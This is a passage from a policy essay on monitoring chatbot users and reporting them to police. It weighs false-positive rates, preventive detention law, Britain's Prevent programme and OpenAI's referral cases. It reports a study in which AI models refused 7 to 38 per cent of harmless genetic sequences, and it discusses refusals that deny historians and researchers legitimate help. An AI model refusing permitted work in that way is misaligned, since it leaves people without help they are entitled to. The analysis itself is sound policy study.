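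Users sometimes state a plan outright, so a chatbot monitor may have better evidence than any of these tools. The clinical research therefore doesn't show how accurate such monitoring could be, but it is a reason to distrust a company's confidence in its own reviewers, who have less time with each case than a psychiatrist and usually don't learn whether they were right.

### The argument over data mining for terrorists

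After the attacks of September 2001, the United States had a similar debate about searching commercial and government records for signs of terrorist planning. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, argued that this could not work. Credit card companies can learn to recognise fraud because they see many thousands of cases a year, but major terrorist attacks are few and differ from one another, so there is no pattern to learn. They noted that even a system that was 99 per cent accurate would wrongly flag about 3 million of the 300 million Americans.

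Jonas and Harper's best example is a search by Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint. In the days after the September 11 attacks, he searched its records for people with characteristics that might suggest ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. His list had 1,200 names, five of them hijackers, so more than 99 per cent were false positives even though he had the benefit of hindsight. Jonas and Harper preferred to start from known suspects and follow their connections, since the authorities had identified two of the hijackers before the attacks and could have found them through ordinary records.

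In testimony to the US Senate, Taipale (2007) defended predictive tools against this paper and argued that controls such as tamper-proof audit records could keep the tools under familiar forms of oversight. Such controls might well stop officials from abusing a list of suspects, but they wouldn't make the list more accurate.

The claim that there is no pattern to learn applies to some chatbot safeguards more than others. A company can train a filter for nerve-agent synthesis from a written list, without data on past attackers. But a monitor that tries to recognise future attackers from their conversations has the problem Jonas and Harper described.

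### What a false alarm costs

Defenders of monitoring can reply that these calculations treat a flag as an accusation, when a person wrongly blocked by a filter only loses an answer. People accept far higher error rates from advertisers. Jonas and Harper point out that more than 90 per cent of targeted mailshots go to people who don't want them, and that each one costs perhaps a dollar and causes a moment's irritation.

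This reply is right about filters. Acting on a flag is worthwhile if the harm it prevents in a true case is greater than the total harm it does to the innocent people flagged for each true case. In the invented example, the monitor alone produces about 1,100 false alarms for every planner. It is clearly worth refusing 1,100 people an answer to obstruct one attacker.

Refusals do obstruct legitimate work. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for dangerous genetic designs, found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 38 per cent of harmless sequences and 83 per cent of toxin sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 7 per cent of the harmless sequences and 76 per cent of the toxin sequences. A biologist who can't use a tool for a third of legitimate work has reason to complain, but can switch to another tool and doesn't have to answer questions from the police.

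A police visit is different because some innocent people would face a search or a lasting police record, and an encounter with armed officers can end in injury or death. Even after human review, the example leaves 12 innocent people for every planner, or 12,000 visits in all.

The case for police visits should count only the protection they add, even if, as someone persuaded by Bostrom's argument might say, preventing a catastrophe would be worth almost any number of mistaken visits. The filter has already withheld the answer, many people planning an attack would fail anyway, and a visit may not stop the others. Police time is also limited, and Jonas and Harper argue that chasing false leads takes investigators away from real ones. A visit can still add something, since a determined attacker may take the same question to another model. That is a good reason to refer someone who has described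 a specific plan and bought materials for it, but not to refer everyone whose score is above a threshold.

Jonas and Harper suggest a useful test, drawn from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Terry v. Ohio*. In that case, an officer had watched men pass a shop window again and again, which fitted the planning of a robbery and did not fit any common lawful activity. The campaigner's question about chlorine also fits the planning of a crime, but it fails the test because people who live near chemical plants have an obvious lawful reason to ask it.

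### Does a narrower target help?

Restricting monitoring to catastrophic misuse lowers the base rate, because far fewer people are preparing a biological attack than are planning some kind of violence. If the target becomes 100 times rarer, the false-positive rate has to fall a hundredfold to keep the same precision.

A clearly defined target should reduce false alarms, because hardly anyone discusses how to make nerve agents by accident. Suppose that narrowing the target from serious violence to catastrophe cuts the base rate from one in a million to one in 100 million, and the false-positive rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent. With the same reviewers, the number of innocent people still flagged after review falls from 12,000 to 1,200, but precision also falls, from 8 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Each remaining flag is therefore weaker evidence against the person flagged.

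A narrow target therefore strengthens the case for a filter but does little to justify automatic referral. If a service had 1.2 billion users who each asked one question a week, even the 0.05 per cent refusal rate of Anthropic's filter would produce 600,000 refusals a week. Those refusals would be bearable, but they would be worthless as a list of suspected weapons-makers.

The other way to improve precision, as Spittal and colleagues' calculation shows, is to narrow the group of people under scrutiny. Done well, this means starting from specific evidence about an individual, such as a tip-off or an attempt to buy a restricted pathogen. But an official without such evidence can pick a group that seems more dangerous than average, such as a religious minority or a protest movement with a violent fringe. Asher's search began this way and first produced a list of 32,000 people.

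## What preventive detention and precautionary policing teach

In preventive detention, the state locks someone up for what it expects them to do, rather than as punishment for something they have done. Precautionary policing starts earlier, when police act on a feared harm before they have enough evidence to justify an arrest or a charge. A company that reports a user over a worrying conversation is often asking the police to act at this early stage, so the long debate about when states may do so applies to these reports too.

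### The presumption of harmlessness

In *Preventive Justice* (2014), Ashworth and Zedner looked for principles that should "guide and limit" the state's use of coercion to prevent harm. They accept prevention, since a state that could stop a murder but let it happen would fail in its duty to protect people. But the state also has a duty to treat people as capable of choice. Someone considering a crime may still decide against it, and detention takes that choice away.

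Ashworth and Zedner argue that the state should presume people harmless unless it has strong evidence that a particular person is dangerous, normally including a past serious violent offence. Even then, the state should have to prove a significant risk of serious harm, show that no milder measure would work, and return to court regularly for review.

Their book also covers stop and search, police containment of crowds, and civil orders, because a state can coerce people without imprisoning them. It criticises Britain's former anti-social behaviour order, or ASBO. A court could use civil procedure to ban someone from a street or from meeting certain friends, and breaking the ban was a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The state could therefore punish people as criminals for conduct that was often lawful in itself.

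In a 2007 article, Zedner borrowed the word "pre-crime" from Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report*, in which police arrest future murderers. She used it to describe a shift in criminal justice from responding to wrongs towards heading off risks. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Pre-crime and pre-punishment* warns that punishing people in advance "opens the way to censure and sanction before they are deserved".

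In a 2009 article on counter-terrorism, the criminologists Jude McCulloch and Sharon Pickering argued that new laws allowed states to coerce people on suspicion alone, and also created crimes out of associations and activities that might come before an attack. Since nobody can have evidence of a crime that hasn't happened, officials have to imagine it, and McCulloch and Pickering thought that prejudice would shape what officials imagined. British law, for example, makes it a crime to collect, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person planned an attack. A list of someone's questions to a chatbot could become evidence in such a case.

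### Acting because nobody knows

Insurers and safety engineers manage risks by estimating how likely they are, while precaution is for harms whose likelihood nobody can estimate. In a 2007 article on the "war on terror", Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster described four features of precautionary government: officials refuse to tolerate any risk, plan for the worst case, concentrate on serious and irreversible damage, and shift the burden of proof onto the suspect. Uncertainty then becomes a reason to act against a student, for example, if an official can't rule out that the student is planning an attack.

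Richard Ericson's *Crime in an Insecure World* (2007) uses the term "counter-law" for what happens when legislators see ordinary legal protections as obstacles to stopping a feared harm. They pass new laws to get around those protections and expand surveillance to find suspects. On this view, the purpose of such laws is to remove safeguards, so reformers who ask for better safeguards have misunderstood them.

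Precaution can still be sensible when a mistake could release a pathogen, because waiting for proof may be worse than acting without it. Bostrom's case for universal surveillance relies on this kind of reasoning, and so did Anthropic's decision to shut down ambiguous biology research. Precaution is much harder to defend when it leads to arrest, because a suspect can't prove that they will never hurt anyone in the way they could answer a burglary charge with an alibi.

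### Whether better prediction would help

Bernard Harcourt's *Against Prediction* (2007) argues that targeting people by their predicted risk can fail even if the prediction is correct, because deterrence depends on how strongly people respond to police attention. In an invented example, a town has 1,000 people in a watched group, of whom 8 per cent offend, and 9,000 others, of whom 6 per cent offend, making 620 offenders. The police move officers from the larger group to the smaller one. If the watched group's rate falls to 7 per cent, it has 10 fewer offenders. If the other group notices the reduced policing and its rate rises to 6.5 per cent, it has 45 more. The total rises to 655, even though the police correctly identified the group with the higher rate.

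Harcourt also describes a ratchet effect, in which police who search one group more often will catch more of its offenders, so the group's share of arrests grows beyond its share of crime. The arrest figures then seem to justify more searches. A chatbot monitor trained on past referrals could learn the same bias, but a weapons filter built from a written list largely avoids this danger.

Christopher Slobogin, an American law professor, accepts that prediction is unreliable but denies that this rules out preventive detention. He argues that the response should be proportionate to the danger, so a longer or more intrusive measure needs stronger proof of a graver risk. He would also reserve outright preventive detention for people whom the threat of punishment doesn't deter, such as a bomber who expects to die, and leave everyone else to the criminal law.

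Slobogin would probably agree with Ashworth and Zedner on many individual cases, since all three require serious harm, proof and the mildest effective measure. Harcourt is more sceptical, because more accurate prediction wouldn't remove the ratchet or the effect on unwatched groups. The deepest disagreement is with Ericson and with McCulloch and Pickering. It is partly empirical, because regulated prevention is worth defending only if the regulations hold when officials are frightened or under political pressure.

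### What courts have required

In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that allows judges to detain defendants before trial because they are dangerous. The majority classed this detention as regulation, not punishment, and relied on the law's limits. The law covered only people already under arrest for serious offences. Prosecutors had to show at a hearing, by clear and convincing evidence, that no conditions of release would keep others safe. Defendants could have a lawyer, testify, question witnesses and appeal against the judge's written decision. The right to a speedy trial limited how long detention could last. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that the government could not escape the presumption of innocence by calling the detention regulation.

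Britain's highest court considered a law with far fewer limits in the Belmarsh case of 2004. After September 2001, Parliament had allowed the government to detain foreign nationals indefinitely, without trial, if it suspected them of terrorism and could not deport them. Most of the judges accepted that the country faced an emergency, but the court ruled eight to one that the detention was incompatible with human rights law. It found the detention disproportionate and discriminatory, since the government considered some British citizens just as dangerous and had managed the threat from them without locking them up. Parliament then replaced the scheme with "control orders", which restricted suspects' movements and contacts. These applied to British citizens too, so Parliament addressed the discrimination partly by increasing the number of people the government could coerce.

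*M v. Germany* (2009) concerned a violent offender who had served his sentence and remained in preventive detention. When a German court ordered the detention, the law capped it at ten years, but Germany later abolished the cap, including for people already detained. The European Court of Human Rights held that extending his detention was an additional penalty imposed after the fact, although Germany argued that it wasn't a penalty. The court also rejected the argument that detention was necessary to stop him from offending again, because his potential future offences were not concrete and specific enough, particularly as to place, time and victims.

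These last three details make a demanding test for predicting violence. A user who names a school and a date would come close to meeting it, but one who writes angrily about politicians for six months would not.

### Bavaria: a counter-terrorism power used on climate activists

Bavaria's police law has long allowed officers to hold people to prevent an imminent offence. The Deutsches Institut für Menschenrechte's _Präventiver Freiheitsentzug für Klima-Aktivist*innen_ (2022) explains that a judge must confirm the custody without delay. Until July 2017 the maximum detention was 14 days. That summer, after Islamist attacks over the previous year in Würzburg, Ansbach and Berlin, the state parliament passed a law for "more effective surveillance of dangerous persons" that raised the maximum to three months and let judges extend it by up to three months at a time. In 2021 parliament reduced the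 maximum to one month, with extensions up to a total of two months.

In November 2022, twelve climate activists in Munich received 30 days of preventive detention, according to a Jacobin (2022) article condemning the practice. They belonged to Last Generation, a group that blocks roads to demand climate action. None had been tried for the offences the police wanted to prevent. By early September 2023, around the time of Munich's international motor show, the group counted 27 supporters in preventive custody.

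The police used Article 17(1) no. 2 of the state's police law, which permits custody if it is indispensable to prevent the imminent commission or continuation of a crime. The provision also covers some administrative offences, and it doesn't mention terrorism or require danger to life. The regional court in Nuremberg held that any crime is enough under the clear wording of the statute (LG Nürnberg-Fürth, 2023). It upheld a police appeal and found that the local judge should have confirmed the custody.

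Other judges applied the proportionality requirement more strictly. In December 2022, one refused to extend an activist's detention in a case about a sit-in blockade and ordered her release, reasoning that detention was disproportionate to minor offences. Whether an activist stayed in detention could therefore depend heavily on which judge heard the case.

Bavaria's constitutional court ruled on the law in June 2023, but did not decide the question that mattered most to the activists. The Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Erfolglose Popularklage gegen Vorschriften des Polizeiaufgabengesetzes* (2023), the court's press release, explains that the court upheld the maximum detention period of one month, extendable to two. The court called two months of custody a serious interference with liberty, but noted that an independent judge sets the length in each case, that the danger must still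 exist, and that the detainee can appeal. It did not review Article 17(1) no. 2, because the complainants had never admissibly challenged that provision and had later dropped the challenge. It dismissed most of their other complaints as inadequately argued.

Bavaria's treatment of the activists is a strong example of repurposing, though inaccurate prediction was not the main problem. Last Generation announced its campaigns, so officers had good reason to expect further blockades. According to court records, in August 2023 the group wanted to provoke 2,000 to 5,000 arrests in a short time to overwhelm the police. Someone stuck in an ambulance behind a blockade might want officers to act. The activists objected that the offence was not serious enough to justify their detention. A month in custody is a severe measure against an offence that might bring only a fine after a trial.

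Parliament raised the maximum length of preventive custody with dangerous attackers in mind, but the new maximum applied to every ground for such custody in the statute, including the existing ground of preventing any crime. Police could therefore use it on people who blocked roads without any further law. An AI provider could make the same mistake if it kept flagged chats longer to catch people planning biological attacks, then applied the longer period to chats flagged for vandalism.

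European human rights law allows preventive custody in some circumstances. In *S., V. and A. v. Denmark* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Danish police could hold football supporters for over seven hours to prevent a fight. The Court required evidence of a concrete and specific offence and expected such custody normally to last hours rather than days, so a thirty-day detention would far exceed the usual limit.

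### Prevent: referral without a crime

Britain's Prevent programme is closer to what a chatbot provider does, because it starts with someone reporting a concern. Schools, hospitals, councils and other public bodies have a legal duty to help stop people from being drawn into terrorism, and anyone else can make a referral. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) says that the programme must consider "susceptibility to involvement in terrorism", so a person need not have committed an offence or settled on an ideology.

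Specialist police officers assess each referral and can close it, point the person to another service, or send the case to a panel called Channel. The panel, chaired by the local council, may offer mentoring, religious guidance or help with education and work. Participation is voluntary, and a referral does not create a criminal record. If someone declines, the police manage any remaining risk.

*'Extreme right-wing' ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme* (Rennolds, 2026) reports a record 10,293 referrals in the year to September 2025, up 39 per cent. ASIS International's *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025* gives the figures for the later stages of the scheme.

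| Year to September 2025 | Cases | Per 100 referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to Prevent | 10,293 | 100 |
| Discussed by a Channel panel | 2,159 | 21 |
| Adopted by Channel | 1,810 | 18 |
| Adopted, and the person accepted support | About 1,010 | 10 |

The 18 per cent adoption rate is the share of referrals in which a panel judged the person to be at risk. It does not measure the programme's precision, because nobody knows how many of those people would have become terrorists. Someone whose case was closed may also have been a real danger. Still, police officers received and assessed people's details in the more than four-fifths of referrals that never became Channel cases.

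Many of those people are children. More than a third of referrals concerned 11- to 15-year-olds, and 18 per cent of all the people referred were autistic. The Children's Commissioner for England found that 79 per cent of 4,715 referrals of children in the year to March 2025 ended without progressing through the programme. Rights & Security International, a campaign group, argues that Prevent is not really consensual, because police share and keep referral data without consent and families usually don't realise that a referral has happened. People can choose whether to accept mentoring only after the referral and data sharing.

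Prevent has also been involved in political disputes. In January 2020, the *Guardian* reported that counter-terrorism police in south-east England had listed the climate group Extinction Rebellion alongside neo-Nazi and Islamist groups in a guide to extremism for teachers and other professionals. The guide treated strong feelings about the environment as a possible warning sign. The police withdrew it and called the listing an error of judgement. A guide like this can do harm even if nobody orders teachers to target protesters, because teachers who have a duty to report may follow it.

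Political referrals can come from any side of politics. Prevent Watch (2026), which campaigns against the programme, carries a *Jewish Chronicle* report about Holly Passmore, an influencer from County Durham who campaigns against antisemitism. Three weeks after she returned from a press trip to Israel, two police officers came to her door because of an anonymous referral. She said they asked about her links to Israel and whether she planned to go back.

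### The pressure to widen Prevent after Southport

The case for broader prevention programmes became much stronger in July 2024, when 17-year-old Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport. He had been referred to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021 because of his interest in school shootings and terrorist attacks, and officers closed his case each time. Anderson (2025), in *Lessons for Prevent*, an official review, says that no clear ideology motivated the killings. Programmes focused on ideology can easily overlook someone like him.

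The government chose to keep Prevent open to people fascinated by extreme violence but who have no ideology. The Home Office's *Response to Lord Anderson's 'Lessons for Prevent' Report* (2026) accepted all the review's recommendations. Official guidance now says that a referral doesn't require a clear ideology, and the Home Office's *Key principles of Prevent* tells teachers and health workers that they needn't identify the type of concern. An education official told the Southport inquiry that an expanded system was needed for children fixated on violence.

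This response is understandable, but the Rudakubana case is weak evidence for collecting more names. The authorities received his name three times and mishandled it. More referrals could make such failures more likely by leaving officers less time for each case. Another of the government's reforms addresses the problem more directly by requiring a senior police officer to approve the closure of any repeat referral.

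People without an identified ideology appear to add a great deal of work and few Channel cases. They made up 56 per cent of referrals in the latest year, but Channel adopted only 7 per cent of them. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) found that panels were discussing more borderline cases, which increased the risk of inconsistent decisions between areas. It also found evidence that Channel helps the people it supports, but called it "inherently difficult to prove" that the programme reduces terrorism. FE Week's *Statutory Prevent duty led to over-reporting of referrals in colleges, review finds* reports an independent commission's concern that counter-terrorism powers could capture behaviour that is "harmful but not terrorist".

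Officials face lopsided incentives because closing the case of a future killer leads to a public inquiry into their decision, while usually only the family finds out when they question a harmless teenager. An AI company's safety staff are in the same position, and a company that has missed one attacker will be tempted to lower its threshold for everybody.

The Home Office's response says that it is working directly with technology companies to find people online who are at risk of engaging with illegal terrorist content, and to refer them to Prevent before they commit an offence. It mentions social media and "other digital platforms" but does not name chatbots. If chatbot providers joined in, they could end up reporting people for being susceptible, which is a far looser standard than making a threat or a plan.

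### Applying the conditions to a chatbot

The scholars who accept regulated prevention and the courts that have reviewed it broadly agree on six conditions. The feared harm should be grave, and the evidence should concern a specific person and a specific danger. The authorities should use the least restrictive measure that would work, and only for a limited time. The person affected should get a hearing, and someone independent should review the decision. Bavaria provided a judge, a time limit and a right of appeal, but these safeguards did not make up for a statute that treated any crime as grave enough, and the state detained people for a month to prevent blockades.

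Refusing to answer is easy to justify as a preventive measure if the filter's written list covers only weapons of mass destruction. The harm is grave, and the request itself is the evidence, so the provider doesn't have to judge the user's character. Few measures are milder, and the restriction ends with the exchange if the company doesn't record the flag under the user's name. A hearing before every refusal would be absurd, so review is more useful when outsiders examine the list and test how often the filter refuses harmless questions.

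Closing an account needs more justification because someone may lose months of work or a tool their job requires, and a ban on linked accounts adds to the loss. A company could often use a milder measure, such as blocking only advanced biology questions. Permanent bans are also hard to reconcile with time limits, so the user should at least be able to reapply.

A hearing would be especially useful in Anthropic's ambiguous biology cases, because the researcher may have the missing information, such as a university post or an approved vaccine project. The company could suspend access first and hold the hearing afterwards, which would keep most of the protection while giving an honest scientist a way to regain access. Existing appeals could serve as this hearing if the company told users why it banned them and someone outside the company could overturn the ban.

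A referral to the police has the gravest consequences and should meet all six conditions. The feared harm should be death or serious injury, which excludes sit-ins and graffiti. *M v. Germany* offers a sensible standard of evidence based on the place, time and victims of the feared harm. A provider won't always know all three, but alarming opinions alone should not justify a referral. The provider should also consider whether refusing help and closing the account would be enough, though these steps won't stop someone who already has what they need.

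The police can't hold a hearing with a suspected attacker before they respond, and a warning from the company might prompt the attack. *Salerno* doesn't require a hearing that early either, since the detention hearing follows an arrest. The company could notify the user once doing so no longer endangers anyone, and an outside body could check a sample of referrals, including those the police dismissed. Time limits should also apply to the records. If the police find nothing, they and the company should delete the file unless they have a specific reason to keep it.

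Reviewers must be independent of the programme they review. Prevent now has an Independent Commissioner, Tim Jacques, but Prevent Watch objects that he used to be the programme's national lead and that his terms of reference allow reports to be "delayed, restricted or withheld" if publication would harm the programme's effective functioning. An AI company that appointed its former head of safety to audit referrals, and kept a veto over publication, would deserve the same criticism.

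### Where the comparison with detention fails

An AI model that refuses to answer a question does not deprive anyone of liberty. Requiring clear and convincing evidence that a user is dangerous before the model may decline to explain nerve-agent synthesis would apply a rule meant for imprisoning people to something much closer to a shopkeeper refusing a sale. Companies, unlike states, can also choose whom they serve within the limits of consumer and discrimination law, and in most places a banned user can open an account with a competitor. These differences weaken if the government directs the refusal or if all the major providers share a list of banned people.

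Monitoring also needs safeguards that detention law doesn't supply. A detainee knows that the state is holding them, so they can call a lawyer and their friends can organise, as they did in Munich, where the first protests took place within days. Chatbot users, like the campaigner who asked about chlorine, generally don't learn that a reviewer has read their conversations, so outside inspectors would have to look for mistakes without waiting for a complaint.

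## When companies report users to the police

The hardest decisions about whether to report someone to the police involve users who have said something alarming but have not described a plan. OpenAI faced such a decision in 2025 about a ChatGPT user who later carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described how the company handled the case (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025, an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. OpenAI banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" and did not refer it to the police.

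The shooting happened eight months later, in February 2026. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account and shared that account with the police. OpenAI's existing system for catching banned users who return had missed it.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting, and O'Leary sent the letter two days later. In it, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under its current criteria. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the thresholds that the automated systems use.

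The letter doesn't describe what the user wrote, so it doesn't help much in judging whether the original decision was reasonable. OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account is also less informative than it sounds, because the company made it knowing what the user went on to do. A better test would be to apply the new criteria to every account that OpenAI banned for violent content that June, with the names removed, and count how many it would now report. A count of three would make the old threshold look like a bad mistake, but if the count were 3,000, the police would have had to find the attacker among thousands of people who never hurt anyone.

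Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police in Britain closed the Southport killer's case three times before his attack. But a referral would have given the Canadian police a chance to intervene, and the ban did nothing to stop someone who may not have needed a chatbot's help.

### What changed in the criteria

| | Decision of June 2025 | Policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
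| Threshold | "Credible and imminent planning" | "Imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
| Target, means and timing of the attack | Apparently important | The user need not state them |
| Who assesses the case | Human reviewers | Human reviewers, with mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases |
| Result for the Tumbler Ridge account | Ban only | Ban and referral |

The change from planning to risk matters most. A reviewer can point to messages that show planning, but risk is a judgement about what a person might do, and it can rest on their mood, their history or a fixation on past killers. In April, OpenAI explained that there "may still be potential risk" of imminent violence even if a user leaves out the target, means and timing. That wording gives the company wide discretion, since almost any violent conversation carries some potential risk.

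There are good reasons for the change. A rule that required a date would miss attackers who don't give the chatbot one. In a 2018 study of 63 active shooters in the United States, the FBI found that just over half had revealed their intentions to somebody beforehand, and such warnings are often vague. However, the FBI studied only people who had attacked, so its study can't show how many others say the same things and do nothing. The requirement for specifics kept most of those people out of police files. It was also close to the standard of place, time and victims that the European Court of Human Rights applied in *M v. Germany*.

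OpenAI seems to have loosened its criteria before the shooting, since O'Leary dates the work with outside experts to "several months ago". The company was already under pressure by then. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* mentions an earlier post in which OpenAI said it could report users who posed an imminent threat to others. That post appeared amid news coverage of violence reportedly linked to ChatGPT, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut.

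### Why thresholds tend to fall

AI companies face the same lopsided incentives as the officials who run Prevent. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had to answer to government ministers and, as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* notes, faced a series of lawsuits for failing to report the attacker. But a user whom the company reports by mistake may never learn who reported them, and has little reason to publicise a police visit about murderous remarks.

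A simple calculation shows how this affects a company's decisions. Let *p* be the probability that a user is a real attacker, *M* the harm of missing one, and *F* the harm that a police visit does to an innocent person. Assume that a visit would stop the attack. A referral then does more good than harm if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose that missing an attacker is 99 times as bad as sending the police to an innocent person. A company should then report a user only if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that the user is an attacker. Among users right at that threshold, the police would visit 99 innocent people for each attacker. But if the company takes all the blame for a missed attack and bears only a tenth of the harm of a mistaken visit, it benefits from lowering the threshold to about 0.1 per cent. Among users at that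 lower threshold, the police would visit about 990 innocent people for each attacker.

The same formula can also produce a threshold that is too high. A company that expects no blame for violence committed elsewhere, and worries about its reputation for privacy, will report too few people. OpenAI may have been in that position in June 2025. A drop in the threshold therefore doesn't prove that it is now too low, but the incentive to lower it can lead companies to go too far.

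### Two hundred referrals in three months

OpenAI has so far made few referrals for a company of its size. It reported more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly one for every six million weekly users. At that rate it would make about 800 a year worldwide, while Britain's Prevent programme receives more than 10,000 a year. OpenAI says that most of its enforcement actions, including bans for violence, involve only the company and the user.

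OpenAI makes far more reports about child safety than about violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, about 300 times its quarterly rate of referrals for violence. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material once they know of it, and hash matching can recognise known images. No comparable duty or technique exists for plans to kill someone. Governments made only 28 emergency requests for users' data in the same six months, so police probably learn of more suspected violence from OpenAI's own referrals than through emergency requests.

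The low number of referrals is evidence against the idea that a chatbot company will report every user who alarms its staff. It is weaker evidence about whether referrals are rising or falling, because OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter. It also doesn't show that the referrals were accurate, since 200 reports could include 150 people about to commit murder or only five.

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI didn't name the countries or agencies that received the referrals, separate threats against particular people from broader plots, or say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Without outcomes, nobody outside the company can estimate how often it was wrong. Even arrests would be an imperfect measure, since an arrest based on a referral may show only that the police believed it.

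OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. Rijo says it will explain how the company trains its systems to detect and investigate violence, and will include anonymised examples and "relevant data". But OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of bans or the number of chats it ends automatically, and it will decide which findings are meaningful. The most useful addition would be the number of referrals that the police investigated and found to be groundless. A company has little reason to volunteer that number, but publishing it would give the company a stronger reason to avoid mistaken referrals and so correct some of the imbalance in its incentives.

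OpenAI announced the report together with several measures short of referring users to the police. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. These steps are much milder than a police visit, and they give the company an option between ignoring a worrying user and reporting them.

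Other measures in the package restrict people who have shown no sign of violence. Teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looks harmless. ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks, and it won't reconstruct how an attacker obtained and used weapons, whatever the "reason for asking". This rule denies historians and journalists some legitimate help. The company is right to make these restrictions its broadest measures, because a mistake here only deprives the user of an answer.

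### A farmer in Brazil

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. It supported the claim with links to two news reports, one about a farmer in Brazil and one about a stalking case in Florida.

The 36-year-old farmer lives in a rural part of the state of Espírito Santo. Police accuse him of planning to kill his eight-year-old son to avoid paying child support. Correio Braziliense's *IA leva homem à prisão por tramar assassinato* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the FBI, which passed the material to a cyber laboratory in Brazil's justice ministry, which passed it to the state's civil police. The police received it on 16 June 2026. Officers arrested him as he left work on 19 June, the day before the date given in the messages for the killing.

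According to the police, the farmer used ChatGPT as a kind of diary. He wrote about hiring a gunman and about attacking schools, churches and public officials, with as many victims as possible. Jornal Pequeno's *Conversas com ChatGPT levam à prisão de pai suspeito de planejar matar* (2026) adds that he researched poisons and claimed that a gunman had refused his offer of 50,000 reais after learning that the target was a child. In another message, he said he wanted to know where his urge to kill people came from.

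The farmer admitted writing the messages but denied intending to act on them. The police seized his phone to find out whether he had tried to hire anyone. He spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

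That objection matters whether or not the farmer is guilty. The chatbot's replies could show that he was writing a story, or that he persisted after it tried to calm him down. They could also show that it encouraged him, which OpenAI would have an interest in keeping quiet. A referral should include both sides of the relevant exchange, because sending only one lets the company influence how the police interpret the conversation.

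Brazil's legal safeguards were stronger than those in the Bavarian cases. The police applied to a court for search and arrest warrants and were investigating a suspected attempted murder. But the other offences under consideration included inciting and glorifying crime, which Brazil's penal code covers only when they are committed in public. A private conversation with a chatbot seems unlikely to qualify. If prosecutors did charge people for such conversations, they would be extending offences meant for public agitators to private writing, such as diaries.

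Jornal Pequeno reports that this was the third Brazilian case of its kind and the first in Espírito Santo. The long route also raises a question of control, because a company in California judged a man in Brazil, and an American police agency received his messages before any Brazilian official did. Direct contacts, like those OpenAI promised Canada, would save time, and the four-day margin in this case was tight. But they would also remove an intermediary that might refuse to pass a dissident's messages to a repressive government.

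### A former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida

In the Florida case, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in South Palm Beach told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. Berrien writes in *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats* that the man thought he was venting in private after the end of a six-month relationship. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that his plan listed places the woman often visited. OpenAI reported him, and a court later sentenced him to eight years' probation, including two with electronic monitoring.

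0dev's *OpenAI reports Florida man to FBI over ChatGPT murder threats*, a short item on an anonymous news site, reports that he pleaded guilty to charges including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill. Florida's definition of aggravated stalking requires repeated following, harassment or cyberstalking, so the plea seems to cover his conduct towards the woman as well as what he typed into ChatGPT. This makes the case the stronger of OpenAI's two examples. The plea doesn't establish that he would have killed her. His sentence included no prison time, which suggests some doubt that he would have, though it may equally reflect a plea bargain.

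Both men named a victim and a time, and the farmer had also discussed several means. A reviewer using the stricter criteria of June 2025 could have referred either man. The two cases therefore support referral in general but not the looser criteria, whose value depends on cases where the user never described a plan. OpenAI also chose these cases itself, and a company looking for examples of success will not pick someone whom the police questioned and released.

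### Making companies publish their criteria

Governments could leave referrals voluntary and regulate only what companies say about them. Canada's Bill C-34 includes a clause on disclosing the criteria for alerting the police. If companies had to disclose their criteria, they couldn't quietly change one from "planning" to "risk", and civil liberties groups could object before the change affected anyone.

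Publishing the criteria for reporting users seems to give attackers little extra help in learning what to avoid saying. OpenAI has already published an outline of its criteria, and someone careful enough to study them could also run an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, with no company watching. A more serious problem is that disclosing a flexible standard reveals very little about how a company applies it. OpenAI could satisfy a loosely worded law by publishing "imminent and credible risk", whether its reviewers applied those words to 200 people a quarter or to 20,000. A useful law would also require companies to disclose the number of referrals, their outcomes and some anonymised examples of cases just above and just below the threshold for referral.

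### Making companies report

A stricter law would require companies to report suspicious users to the authorities, as banks must report suspicious transactions. American banks file suspicious activity reports with a specialised office in the Treasury. A bank has legal protection from being sued by the customer over a report, must not tell the customer about it, and can face heavy penalties for failing to file one.

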